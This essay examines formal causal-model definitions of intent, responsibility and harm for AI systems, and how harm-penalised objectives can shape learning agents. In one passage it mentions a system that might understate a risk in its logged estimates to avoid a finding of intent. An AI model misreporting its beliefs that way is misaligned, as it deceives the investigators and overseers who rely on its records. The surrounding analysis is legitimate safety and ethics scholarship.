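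The choice of variables can also affect whether an agent counts as intending an outcome. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back towards the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If one variable stands for both, that person also intends his death.

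Under this test, nobody intends a side effect, however certain it is, but criminal law is stricter. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) bases its definitions mainly on English and American law. It discusses a man who plants a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die if the bomb explodes. Ashton calls this oblique intent. An agent obliquely intends a result if it intends something else and is almost certain that its action, or the success of its plan, will also cause that result.

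Because the test refers to the plan's success, it covers an unreliable bomb. If the bomb explodes only half the time, the deaths are far from certain when the man plants it but almost certain if his plan works. He would have the same intent if the police had sold him a fake bomb, because the test uses his beliefs.

Side effects may be more important for AI systems. Suppose the agent in case one earned a reward for filling orders quickly and was almost certain that the dose would injure the patient. The injury contributed nothing to its reward, so the agent didn't intend it under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, but it did obliquely intend the injury under Ashton's definition.

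Ashton's definition of direct intent is less convincing. It requires the agent to have had a choice, to be able to observe the result, to foresee that its action could cause the result, and to aim at it. But the last condition also counts as met if another action was less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this by saying that courts do the same when they infer a defendant's aim from his conduct. But a surgeon who performs a risky operation could have declined, which would have been less likely to cause a death. The rule therefore implies that the surgeon directly intends a death he is trying to prevent. It also implies that the bomber directly intends the passengers' deaths, so few cases would count as only oblique intent.

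### Beckers's definition of moral responsibility

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, combines causation and belief in one definition. An agent that had control over its action is morally responsible for an outcome if it meets two further conditions:

- Causal condition: the action caused the outcome.
- Epistemic condition (about what the agent believed): the agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

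Beckers compares this with two rival definitions. He assembled the first from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work, though they never stated it as a definition of responsibility. It uses the modified definition of causation and requires that the agent could have made the outcome less likely. The second, from a 2012 paper by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, uses a form of the NESS test and requires that the agent could have reduced its own chance of causing the outcome.

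In one case that counts against Braham and van Hees's account, a bomb explodes if either of two switches is on. Assassin 2 thinks there is a 60% chance that assassin 1 will turn on the first switch. He turns on the second, which raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%. The first switch stays off, so the bomb explodes because of him.

However, if the first switch is on, leaving the second off activates an additional detonator, which makes leaving it off a cause of the explosion. Turning the second switch on therefore had a 0.4 chance of causing the explosion, and leaving it off had a 0.6 chance. Assassin 2 chose the action that was less likely to be a cause, so he is not responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition. Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome should take priority over the probability of causing it.

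The firing squad example also counts against the other rival definition. Suppose all ten marksmen now have live bullets, and each is certain that the others will kill the prisoner. No marksman can make the death less likely, so under that definition each has blameworthiness 0 and nobody is responsible. Beckers calls this unacceptable. The marksmen do meet his epistemic condition, because each could avoid causing the death by holding his fire, even though the prisoner would be just as likely to die.

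Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accepted a similar consequence. In their example, a man votes for a candidate whom the army will install regardless of the result. If the army is certain to succeed, they think it reasonable to give the voter blameworthiness 0 for the outcome, though they add that such certainty is unrealistic. Zero blameworthiness may be right for the voter, but Beckers's rule is safer for judging AI agents. Without it, an agent that approved an overdose could escape responsibility because it was sure that another system would have approved it anyway.

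Beckers also rejects the modified definition of causation, for two reasons. The first is a variation on the loaded-gun case, in which C shoots the prisoner only because B doesn't fire the gun that A loaded. If A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, C would not have shot and the prisoner would have lived. The modified definition therefore counts A's loading the gun as part of a cause, although nobody fired that gun.

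The second reason comes from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders his followers to join him in shooting a victim. They all shoot at once, and any one shot would have been fatal. Without the leader's decision nobody would have shot, so that decision is a cause by itself. A follower's shot is neither a cause nor part of one, because the victim would have died without it and AC3 prevents adding it to the leader's decision. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable.

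Beckers replaces the modified definition with his counterfactual NESS definition. It applies the NESS test link by link along a path from the action to the outcome, and requires that some alternative action would not have caused the outcome along the same path or part of it. Under this definition, the followers' shots are causes and A's loading isn't.

Beckers's graded version compares the action with the best alternative, meaning the one that makes the outcome least likely and, if several are equal, makes the agent least likely to cause it. If the agent is responsible, the degree is

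(increase in the probability of the outcome) + α × (increase in the probability of causing it)

where α sets the weight of the second term, which counts as 0 if it is negative. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot would have killed. Assassin 1 almost always shoots and assassin 2 almost never does, say with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and each knows the other's habits. Assassin 1's shot raised the probability of death from 0.1 to 1 by his own estimate, and assassin 2's raised it from 0.9 to 1. If α is 0.5, their degrees are 1.4 and 0.6. The scale can therefore go above 1, unlike the other measures.

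Beckers found some support for this ordering in experiments by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado. When either action was enough to cause the outcome, people assigned more responsibility to the agent who acted typically. When the outcome needed both actions, they assigned more to the agent who acted untypically. The formula predicts this reversal. If the victim dies only when both assassins shoot, assassin 2 expects his shot to raise the probability of death by 0.9, while assassin 1 expects an increase of only 0.1.

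Neither of Beckers's two conditions involves duty, so a stranger who sees the homeowner's flowers wilting and knows that the gardener hasn't come meets both. An investigator can excuse strangers who were unaware of the flowers on that basis alone, but needs a standard of normal behaviour to excuse the rest.

### What an AI system can be said to believe

All these calculations need probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admitted that agents don't "have" complete probabilities and preferences, and that working them out takes effort. For the agent in case two, an investigator could look in three places. Invented figures show how much the choice can matter:

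| Source of the beliefs | Chance of injury if silent | Chance after an alert | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores in the agent's logs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Its behaviour on similar orders | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The vendor's test results | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Logged risk scores are the most direct evidence of what an agent believed. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that they couldn't take the top off a man's head and look at his intent, but points out that somebody with access to an algorithm can inspect its estimates. Those estimates may be badly wrong, though, and Ashton thinks a system could conceivably underestimate a risk to avoid a finding of intent. An investigator can address this by judging the agent on the beliefs it ought to have had. It is still unclear whether the standard should be a reasonable person or a reasonable algorithm, since people are poor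 judges of what an algorithm should know.

Some systems make no such estimates. Model-free reinforcement learning, for example, trains a system to choose actions that earn high rewards without predicting what each action will bring about. The investigator would have to infer the system's beliefs from its behaviour, which is difficult because an action reflects both beliefs and preferences. The agent may have stayed silent because it judged the dose safe, or because it judged the dose dangerous but gave the injury little weight.

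*Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case that Ashton describes, depended on what a program's designer knew. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led to automatic trades at about 250 times the going rate, and the exchange cancelled them. It argued that B2C2 knew the trades rested on a mistake. B2C2's program had traded at a price that its programmer had set months earlier for a market with no data. Since the program always gave the same output for the same input, the court examined what the programmer knew when he wrote it. The court found no proof that he knew the price would only ever be accepted by mistake, and the exchange lost.

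That method is harder to apply to a system that learned its behaviour. The vendor's test results are also better evidence about the vendor than about the agent. If the vendor knew that silence carried a 0.30 chance of injury, the action to assess is the vendor's decision to release the agent, which has its own alternatives and costs.

### Whether a machine can be blamed at all

These calculations may seem misplaced if an AI system isn't something anyone can blame. Blame usually presupposes someone who can understand that an action was wrong and answer for it. The law also doesn't treat algorithms as persons, so they can't commit crimes. Ashton mentions the Random Darknet Shopper, a Swiss art project that bought random items, including ecstasy tablets, from illegal online markets. The prosecutor considered charges but dropped them once satisfied that nobody would sell or consume the drugs.

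Beckers replies that his definition needs only a minimal kind of agency. The system must have a set of possible actions, and he counts any action as under its control if it results from its program running correctly. He also holds that an agent must be responsible for an outcome to be blameworthy for it, but can be responsible without being blameworthy.

This reply succeeds as a defence of a weaker claim, that one can calculate whether a system caused an outcome it had the information to avoid. A developer could use the same calculation to make a system avoid such outcomes. The reply doesn't show that the system deserves resentment or punishment. The control condition is also little help in assessing a system that learned its behaviour, because a program running exactly as its developers built it can produce a harmful order.

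Ashton argues more broadly that machines could have intentions. The law already attributes crimes to companies, and crows make hooked tools and plan how to use them, so intention may not require a human mind. He concedes that companies might qualify only because they consist of people.

He also gives a practical reason to define intent for systems that can't be punished. An accessory is normally guilty only if somebody else commits the crime. If an algorithm can't commit one, its owner can't be an accessory, even if the owner knew what it was likely to do. Proof that the algorithm intended the harm would make it harder for the owner to claim ignorance, though it wouldn't prove that the owner intended the harm too.

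## Deciding whether someone was harmed

An agent can cause an outcome that harms nobody. If the agent in case one had ordered a different brand of the same drug at the right dose, it would have caused the patient to receive that brand but would not have harmed the patient. An investigator therefore has to establish harm as well as causation.

The account of harm that philosophers discuss most is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an event harms somebody who would have been better off without it. Beckers and colleagues translate it into three conditions:

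- The action was X = x and the outcome was o.
- If X had been x′, the outcome would have been o′.
- The person is worse off in o than in o′.

The overdose in case one meets all three, because the patient would not have been injured without it. But the philosopher Ben Bradley wrote in 2012 that the account faces seemingly fatal counterexamples, two of which he considered very serious problems. He called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved concepts.

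One problem is preemption. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The comparative account therefore wrongly implies that the heart attack did not harm him. The but-for test fails in the same way for Suzy's stone.

The other problem is distinguishing harm from a failure to benefit. In one example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the comparative account implies that Batman harmed him, but few people would say he did.

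### From Bontly's account to a formal definition

Some philosophers define harming a person as causing a state that is bad for them. In Thomas Bontly's 2016 version, an event e harms a person if e, rather than an alternative event e′, causes a state s rather than another state s′, and the person is worse off in s than in s′.

Bontly's account can handle the heart attack case if "causes" is defined to cover preemption, but Beckers and his co-authors complain that philosophers who define harm this way never define causation formally. The golf clubs case also remains a problem. Keeping the clubs rather than giving them to Robin caused him to have no clubs rather than a set, which leaves him worse off, so the account counts keeping them as harming him.

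The definition that Beckers and colleagues published in 2022 switches to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of "causes" and adds a default utility, d. An outcome can count as harm only if it leaves the person's well-being below d. The model has a single outcome variable, O, and gives each of its values a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). O includes everything that matters to the person, so that one part of the outcome can't be held fixed while another changes. The utilities are usually the person's own, but if a parent refuses a child ice cream, one might use the parent's.

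An investigator who has chosen the utilities and the default then checks up to three conditions:

1. H1: The actual outcome is worse than the default, u(o) < d. If it isn't, there was no harm.
2. H2: For some alternative action x′ and some better outcome o′, the action rather than x′ caused o rather than o′. The investigator may freeze other variables at their actual values, as in the causation test. If H1 and H2 hold, the action harmed the person.
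3. H3: With the same alternative x′ and nothing frozen, the person would have done at least as well as they actually did. If this holds too, the action strictly harmed the person.

Batman's case has the same equations as the two-stones case, with the heart attack in place of Suzy's throw and the cannonball in place of Billy's. The default is being alive, so H1 holds. If the investigator freezes the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so H2 holds. With nothing frozen, he would have died anyway, which is no worse than what happened, so H3 also holds and the heart attack strictly harmed him.

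In the golf clubs example, H2 holds because Robin would have had the clubs if Batman had given them to him. But nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect them. If the default is having no clubs, H1 fails and Batman did not harm him. If instead Batman were a professional golfer, and had bought clubs for Robin, his caddy of many years, at the start of every season, the default would plausibly be having a set of clubs. Batman would then harm Robin by keeping them.

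Tipping raises the same issue. Suppose a diner considers tipping a waiter but decides not to. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, the default is a tip, so the diner harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip, so the diner does no harm. The equations are the same in both countries, and the utilities can be too.

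### A car that swerves into a fence

An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway and will hit it in 8 seconds. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. The software steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob much less severely than hitting the stationary car would have.

Beckers and his co-authors give Bob a utility of 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for hitting the stationary car. C is 1 if the stationary car is there, F is 1 if the software steers towards the fence, FH is 1 if the car hits the fence, and CH is 1 if it hits the stationary car:

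- F = C
- FH = F
- CH = C AND NOT FH
- O = 0.5 if FH is 1, O = 0 if only CH is 1, and O = 1 if both are 0

| Situation | FH | CH | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No swerve, nothing frozen | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No swerve, CH frozen at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the default is no injury, H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 holds because of the third row, which shows that if we hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car, Bob would have been unhurt had the car not swerved. H3 fails because Bob's utility is 0 in the second row, so the swerve harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him.

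The philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg think there is no harm in a case like this, and the third row does describe a strange world, in which the car drives straight at an obstacle without hitting it. The manufacturer can use the concept of strict harm to make a similar point. It can admit that the swerve harmed Bob but argue that it was justified, because whenever an action causes harm but not strict harm, the alternative would have caused strict harm.

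Bob disagrees about the car's options. He says it could have alerted him, and he could then have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. His model has a third value, F = 2, for an alert. If he is right about his driving, his utility after an alert would have been 1 without holding any variables fixed. H3 then holds, and the car's swerve strictly harmed him.

Tests on drivers could show whether Bob's claim is plausible. Deciding which options belong in the model is harder. If the model includes only the options the manufacturer programmed, a company could avoid findings of strict harm by building products with fewer options. An investigator should therefore include any option a reasonable manufacturer would have provided, and say so.

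### Rescues and forced choices

The choice of variables matters in rescues too. In an example from Seana Shiffrin, Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river and accidentally breaks her arm. In the first model that Beckers and his co-authors consider, Veronica can only rescue Betty this way or leave her in the water, and Betty either drowns or survives. The rescue does not harm Betty in that model. If Veronica could also have saved her without breaking the arm, the rescue harms Betty when the default is being safe and unhurt, but not when it is drowning.

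The two-option verdict changes, however, if the investigator models the river like the highway, with one variable for the broken arm, another for drowning, and a third possible outcome in which Betty is safe and unhurt. If the investigator holds fixed the fact that Betty did not drown and removes the rescue, Betty is unhurt. With being safe and unhurt as the default, Veronica therefore harmed her, though not strictly. Strict harm gives the same answer in both two-option models, so it is the better test of a rescue.

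H2 requires a better alternative outcome because the default may be unattainable. For some diseases, surgery can only bring temporary relief. A patient who gets that relief is still below the default of full health, but it would be odd to say that successful surgery harmed them. In another case, Barney takes pill A and is partly cured. He is still below the default, but taking A didn't harm him, because nothing could have helped him without it and he would have been worse off. Not taking pill B as well did harm him, because the two pills together would have cured him completely.

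H3 gives a less convincing result for forced choices. Suppose a parent must choose which of two children will live, and the other will die. The parent regards the two results as equally bad and chooses child 1. Beckers and colleagues freeze the fact that child 1 lives and switch the choice to child 2, and then both children live. So H2 holds, and H3 holds because the other choice would have been just as bad. The choice therefore strictly harms the parent, and by the same reasoning, choosing child 2 would too. This calculation also freezes one child's survival, which is part of the outcome, although the single variable O was meant to prevent that. An AI system forbidden to cause strict harm would have no permitted action in such a case.

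### How much harm

To compare actions, one needs an amount. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define the harm relative to a better outcome o′ as

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

where o′ is an outcome that some alternative action would have led to, possibly with other variables frozen. If there are several such outcomes, the harm is the largest amount the formula gives. If the action caused nothing, the harm is 0.

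Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100 and the waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100. The customary tip is 20%, so the default utility d is 0.2. Alice can tip at most $5 because that is all the cash she has. If she leaves $5, the harm is 0 because she could not have left more. If she leaves $1, the harm is min(0.2, 0.05) − 0.01 = 0.04. If she had $30, leaving all of it would maximise the waiter's utility, but any tip of $20 or more would cause no harm.

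Because the formula takes a minimum, a low default can reduce the harm, but a high default can't raise it above the loss that the best alternative would have avoided. In case one, suppose the utilities are 0.8 for the correct dose, 0.4 for no order and 0.2 for the overdose (these numbers are invented). With a default of 0.8, the overdose causes a harm of 0.6. Raising the default to 1, perfect health, leaves the harm at 0.6 because the correct dose was the best available option. Lowering it to 0.4, the utility of going untreated, reduces the harm to 0.2.

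Beckers and his co-authors also allow the default to be a range, so that an outcome can be neither a harm nor a benefit. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a present costing between $15 and $20, a cheaper present harms the child, a more expensive one benefits the child, and one within that range does neither.

*Quantifying Harm* leaves out H3 because it rarely matters, but it matters in the car example. Suppose hitting the fence has a utility of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Swerving then causes harm of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, because with CH frozen Bob would have been unhurt. Driving straight on causes harm of min(1, 0.4) − 0 = 0.4, because the best alternative was the fence. A car that minimised harm by this formula would hit the stationary car and leave Bob with the worse injury. Beckers and colleagues mention a variant that sets the harm to 0 whenever H3 fails. It gives 0 for swerving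 and 0.4 for driving on, so designers should use it wherever a system may have to choose the lesser of two injuries.

Calculating the amount of harm can be slow in a large model. Deciding whether an action caused harm is DP-complete, like deciding whether it was a cause. Any question about causation becomes one about harm if the outcome has a utility of 0 when it occurs and 1 when it doesn't, with a default of 1. An algorithm can find the amount of harm by binary search, as it can for the degree of responsibility, but each check can be hard. Beckers and his co-authors expect most practical models to be small enough to check every possibility, and if the but-for test is sufficient, one only has to try each alternative action once.

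### Risk and probability weighting

An agent doesn't know the context before it acts, so the natural approach is to multiply the harm in each context by its probability and add the results. Minimising this expected harm can lead to a different action from maximising expected utility.

In one example, a drug keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), while surgery either cures the patient (utility 1) or, with a small probability p, kills them (utility 0). If p is below 0.5, surgery has the higher expected utility, and it also has the lower expected harm when the default is full health. But if the patient has taken the drug for years and is used to living with it, so that the default is 0.5, the drug has an expected harm of 0 and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p. Minimising harm then means staying on the drug, which is good enough, instead of risking death for a cure.

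People don't always choose the option with the lowest expected harm. Suppose a manufacturer must choose whether its driverless cars drive at the speed limit, with a one in a million chance of a fatal crash per trip, or at 80% of it, with half that chance. A fast safe trip has a utility of 1, a slow safe trip 0.9, and death −1,000,000. With a default utility of 1, driving at the limit has an expected harm of about 0.5 per trip and driving slowly about 0.1. Yet in the example most people prefer the faster car, even after seeing the figures.

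Beckers and his co-authors handle this with probability weighting, which replaces each probability with the weight that people seem to give it:

weighted expected harm = Σ w(Pr(u)) × (harm in context u)

If people treat a one in two million chance as 0, the faster car has a weighted harm of 0, while the slower one still has 0.1. In other cases people give small probabilities too much weight. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that road deaths rose significantly as a result.

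Alastair Norcross described three events that seem to rank in a circle, each worse than the next. One premature death seems worse than five million moderate headaches. The headaches seem worse than five million people each running a one in a million risk of death, since people with headaches will accept that risk by driving out to buy medicine. But the same risk seems worse than one premature death when it comes from poisonous gas in a city. Weighting the two risks differently removes the circle, because people ignore the familiar risk of driving and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas.

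This explains the judgements without justifying them. Over a billion trips, the faster cars would kill about 1,000 people and the slower ones about 500. A manufacturer that set the weight to 0 would be choosing the extra 500 deaths because its customers don't think about them. Beckers and his co-authors allow for this objection by saying that a policymaker has to consider how people ought to weigh risks as well as how they do. They also suggest that people may have good reason to accept higher risks from activities they regard as part of normal life.

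### Harm to several people

The simplest way to measure harm to a group is to add up the harm to each member. Beckers and his co-authors apply this method to a familiar case against maximising total utility. Five hospital patients will each die without a transplant of a different organ, and a healthy man walks past. Killing him for his organs would save all five. The researchers take the default to be that everybody continues in their current state of health, and conclude that taking the organs harms the man while leaving him alone harms nobody.

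That conclusion needs a particular reading of "current state of health". The patients are alive now but will soon die. If their default is being alive, as Batman's was, then not operating leaves all five below it, and operating would have saved them. With a utility of 1 for life and 0 for death, leaving the man alone causes a total harm of 5 and killing him a total harm of 1. To get the intended verdict, the modeller has to set the patients' default at the death they are heading for, presumably because they have no right to another person's organs. That is a moral judgement, and the modeller makes it before calculating any harm.

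Adding up individual harms also ignores how a policy distributes them. Suppose a policy for 100,000 people causes one unit of harm to 1,000 of them. The total is the same whether a lottery picks the 1,000 or they are all the residents of one neighbourhood, though many people would object more strongly to the second policy. Beckers and colleagues therefore list in advance the groups that a policy should not single out. If the average expected harm in a listed group exceeds the average for everybody by more than β, they add a penalty α to the total. Under the lottery, each person has an expected harm of 0.01, so there is no penalty. If everybody knows the harm will fall on the neighbourhood, its average expected harm is 1, and the penalty applies if β is below 0.99.

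They suggest that this could also protect the man outside the hospital, because a group may consist of one person. But whether it does depends on who else is in the model. The following calculation keeps the patients' default at being alive and lists every group of up to five people. If the model includes only the man and the five patients, killing him puts his harm 5/6 above the average, while sparing him puts the patients' harm only 1/6 above it. A β between these figures penalises only the killing. If the model includes the whole town, the average is close to 0 in both cases, so sparing him is penalised too and the total again favours killing him.

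### Whether the default decides the verdict

One objection is that the choice of default utility determines the verdict. The verdict on the waiter changes from one country to another only because the default does, and Beckers and his co-authors offer no general method for choosing it. If two people have to agree on what someone could expect before they can agree on whether that person was harmed, the definition may seem only to restate a judgement they had already made.

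Beckers and colleagues reply that reasonable people do disagree about harm, and that a definition should show where they disagree. Two people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may be using different defaults. The family and the hospital can also describe their disagreement about the missed brain tumour as a disagreement about which default to use.

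This answer works well for an investigator, who can report the verdict under each default and say what each side would have to defend. The choice of default doesn't settle everything, since pill A doesn't harm Barney under any default, and Bob and the manufacturer can agree on the default and still disagree about strict harm. But the answer doesn't help someone who has to write a rule in advance. A law that forbids AI systems to cause harm would leave companies to choose the defaults unless it named them.

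There is little evidence about how people choose defaults. Beckers and his co-authors cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues, in which people offered the same gambles chose differently depending on whether the setting was one of high or low rewards. Either a default that changes with the setting or a change in the utilities themselves would explain this. Rigoli and colleagues favor the second explanation, but the experiments cannot distinguish the two.

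Richens, Beard and Thompson, who compare an agent's choice with a default action instead of a default utility, raise a different objection. In their example, Batman again keeps his golf clubs. Unknown to him, Eve plans to rob Robin, and she does, though she would not have dared if Robin had been holding a club. If the default is that Robin has no clubs and keeps his money, H1 and H2 hold, so Batman counts as having harmed Robin. Richens, Beard and Thompson think that Batman merely failed to benefit him, as in the original story.

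Beckers and his co-authors accept the verdict but deny that it is a criticism of Batman. They consider a judgement of harm morally neutral, since forest fires also cause harm, and they treat blame as a separate question. They give the same answer to another objection, about a case in which Alice steals from Bob and somebody reimburses him before he notices. Under their definition, Bob is not harmed, while Richens and his co-authors insist that stealing is harmful regardless.

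Beckers and colleagues' claim of neutrality is hard to reconcile with how they choose defaults. In the golf club case, they asked what Robin was entitled to expect, which is partly a moral question. Their reply about the robbery also has a problem, because a default utility applies to the outcome and so can't distinguish between people whose inaction led to the same outcome. If the homeowner's default is living flowers, every stranger who could have watered them harmed her, along with the gardener. Avoiding this would require adding a normality ordering to the causation test inside H2. They acknowledge that causation sometimes needs such norms but set the issue aside because it isn't specific to harm.

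### Use in safety specifications

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems safety guarantees like those engineers expect for aircraft. Developers would need a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, and a verifier that proves either that the system meets the specification or that the probability of a violation is below some limit. One possible specification is that the system never does anything that may plausibly harm a human, which requires a definition of harm. The paper, which Halpern co-authored, presents the default-utility definition in an appendix as "an appealing starting point".

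The appendix simplifies causation to the but-for test, which would be dangerous in a real specification. Beckers and his co-authors describe a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp when a rebel group is about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so under the but-for test the bombing did not harm them, and a verifier using that test would approve it. The full definition counts the bombing as harm, for the same reason as Batman's heart attack.

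Dalrymple and colleagues say that implementing the definition in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge". They also warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it. Leaving out H3 creates a similar risk, because a car that minimised the resulting measure could choose the worse crash. The definition also needs a default, and the version of *Quantifying Harm* revised after Halpern's death in February 2026 still leaves the factors that determine it to future research.

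## Making a learning system avoid causing harm

A hypothetical disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, so a system that learns to maximise survival would rank them equally. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, point out that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because it never kills anybody who would have lived without it.

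An investigator can examine each death afterwards, but a system that has to choose a treatment needs a measure of harm that it can calculate in advance and include in its training objective.

### Harm compared with a default action

The measure that Richens and his co-authors proposed compares the agent's action with a default action, such as giving no treatment. Write a for the action taken, ā for the default action, x for the circumstances, y for the outcome and U for the person's utility. Once the outcome is known, the counterfactual harm is

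h(a, x, y) = Σ Pr(ā would have led to y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

where the sum covers every outcome y* that the default action could have had. The probability takes account of what actually happened, as in the earlier calculation for a case with missing logs. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only cases in which the person would have been better off count. The formula for benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. To find the expected harm before acting, one averages h over the outcomes the action might have.

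Applying this to the two treatments requires a model of how each patient would respond to every option. Richens and his co-authors give patients three independent features:

- Half are robust, meaning that they survive without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1, which has no effect on them.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2, which kills them.

With a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm is the share of patients who die after treatment but would have lived without it. Under Treatment 1, only patients who are resistant and not robust die. They would also have died without treatment, so the expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 harms patients who are allergic and robust, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

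### Benefit minus harm

The expected benefit is the share of patients who survive after treatment but would have died without it. It is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for treatment 2. Subtracting the harm gives 0.3 for both treatments, which is also the difference between the treated survival rate of 0.8 and the untreated rate of 0.5. Theorem 1 in *Counterfactual harm* says that this always holds:

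(expected utility of a) − (expected utility of ā) = (expected benefit of a) − (expected harm of a)

The proof takes three steps:

1. For any two numbers p and q, max(0, p − q) − max(0, q − p) = p − q, because at least one of the two maximums is 0.
2. Let p be a person's utility under the action and q the same person's utility under the default. The left side is then that person's benefit minus that person's harm.
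3. Average over everybody. This gives the theorem, provided that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

It follows that an agent that maximises expected utility will accept one more unit of harm in exchange for one more unit of benefit. To change that exchange rate, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty:

V = U − λh

V is the harm-penalised utility, and λ is the agent's harm aversion. An extra unit of harm now takes 1 + λ extra units of benefit to offset. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the agent prefers treatment 1, as doctors do.

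### An assistant that manages an investment

A penalty for harm works differently from a penalty for risk. Suppose Alice has invested $80, and her return is normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone (K = 1).

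| Agent | What it maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | expected return | multiplies the investment by 20 |
| 2 | expected return − λ × variance | cancels if λ is above 0.003125, otherwise multiplies by at least 1.6 |
| 3 | expected return − λ × expected harm | makes the $10 trade if λ is above about 11.9, otherwise multiplies by 20 |

Agent 1 maximises the expected harm as well as the return. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

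Agent 2 uses the standard approach from portfolio theory, but it never makes the $10 trade, although the trade always leaves Alice better off. The trade scores 110 − 10,000λ because it leaves the variance of the return at 10,000. If λ is 0.002, the trade scores 90, while multiplying the investment by 2.5 scores 125. If λ is 0.004, the trade scores 70 and cancelling scores 80. Alice had accepted the market's ups and downs before the assistant got involved, but variance doesn't distinguish them from losses the assistant causes. Cancelling removes the variance, but it costs Alice about $51 in returns on average, counting only the cases where she would have done better.

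Agent 3 distinguishes these losses, but it isn't cautious in the ordinary sense. Multiplying the investment by 20 has an expected harm of about $158 and raises the expected return by $1,900, so even an agent with a λ of 10 would do it. Making an assistant avoid large gambles would require a very high λ or a separate penalty for risk.

### Why a factual objective can become harmful

Most machine learning uses a factual objective, which depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes. Survival, cost, user ratings and agent 2's penalty for variance are all factual in this sense. Richens and his co-authors set out to prove that no factual objective avoids needless harm in every environment, which would mean that developers can't rule out such harm just by choosing a better factual objective.

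An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For example, treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if an agent could maximise it and still take a strictly harmful action.

The theorems allow for shifts in the environment, which are changes in how actions lead to outcomes. The agent may retrain from scratch after a shift, but its objective stays the same. Theorems 3 and 4 also assume that the person's utility is "outcome dependent" for certain actions. This means that for any two of these actions, the best result of either is better for the person than the worst result of the other. The assumption would fail for a patient who would rather die with treatment than live without it.

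- Theorem 2: for any utility function, environment and default action, maximising the expected value of U − λh is never strictly harmful if λ is above 0.
- Theorem 3: if utility is outcome dependent for the default action and one other action, some shift makes maximising the person's expected utility strictly harmful.
- Theorem 4: if utility is outcome dependent for the default action and two other actions, then for every factual objective there is some shift that makes it strictly harmful.

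Theorem 2 follows almost directly from the definition. If another action had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, it would have a higher value of U − λh, so the agent would have chosen it instead.

An invented example shows the idea behind Theorem 4. Without treatment, 50 of every 100 patients survive. The agent must give either treatment A or treatment B, and 50 of every 100 patients survive with each. Survival with B is independent of survival without treatment, so 25 of the 50 patients who die after B would have lived without it. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which patients survive with A.

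| | Whom A saves | Harm from A, per 100 patients | Harm from B, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | the 50 who would have lived anyway | 0 | 25 |
| World 2 | the 50 who would have died | 50 | 25 |

Treatment A is less harmful than B in world 1 and more harmful in world 2. But every treatment has the same survival rate in both worlds, so a factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both. If the objective ranks A and B differently, the agent picks the more harmful one in one of the worlds. If it ranks them equally, the agent could pick the more harmful one in either world. Retraining doesn't help, because records of treatments and outcomes look the same in both worlds.

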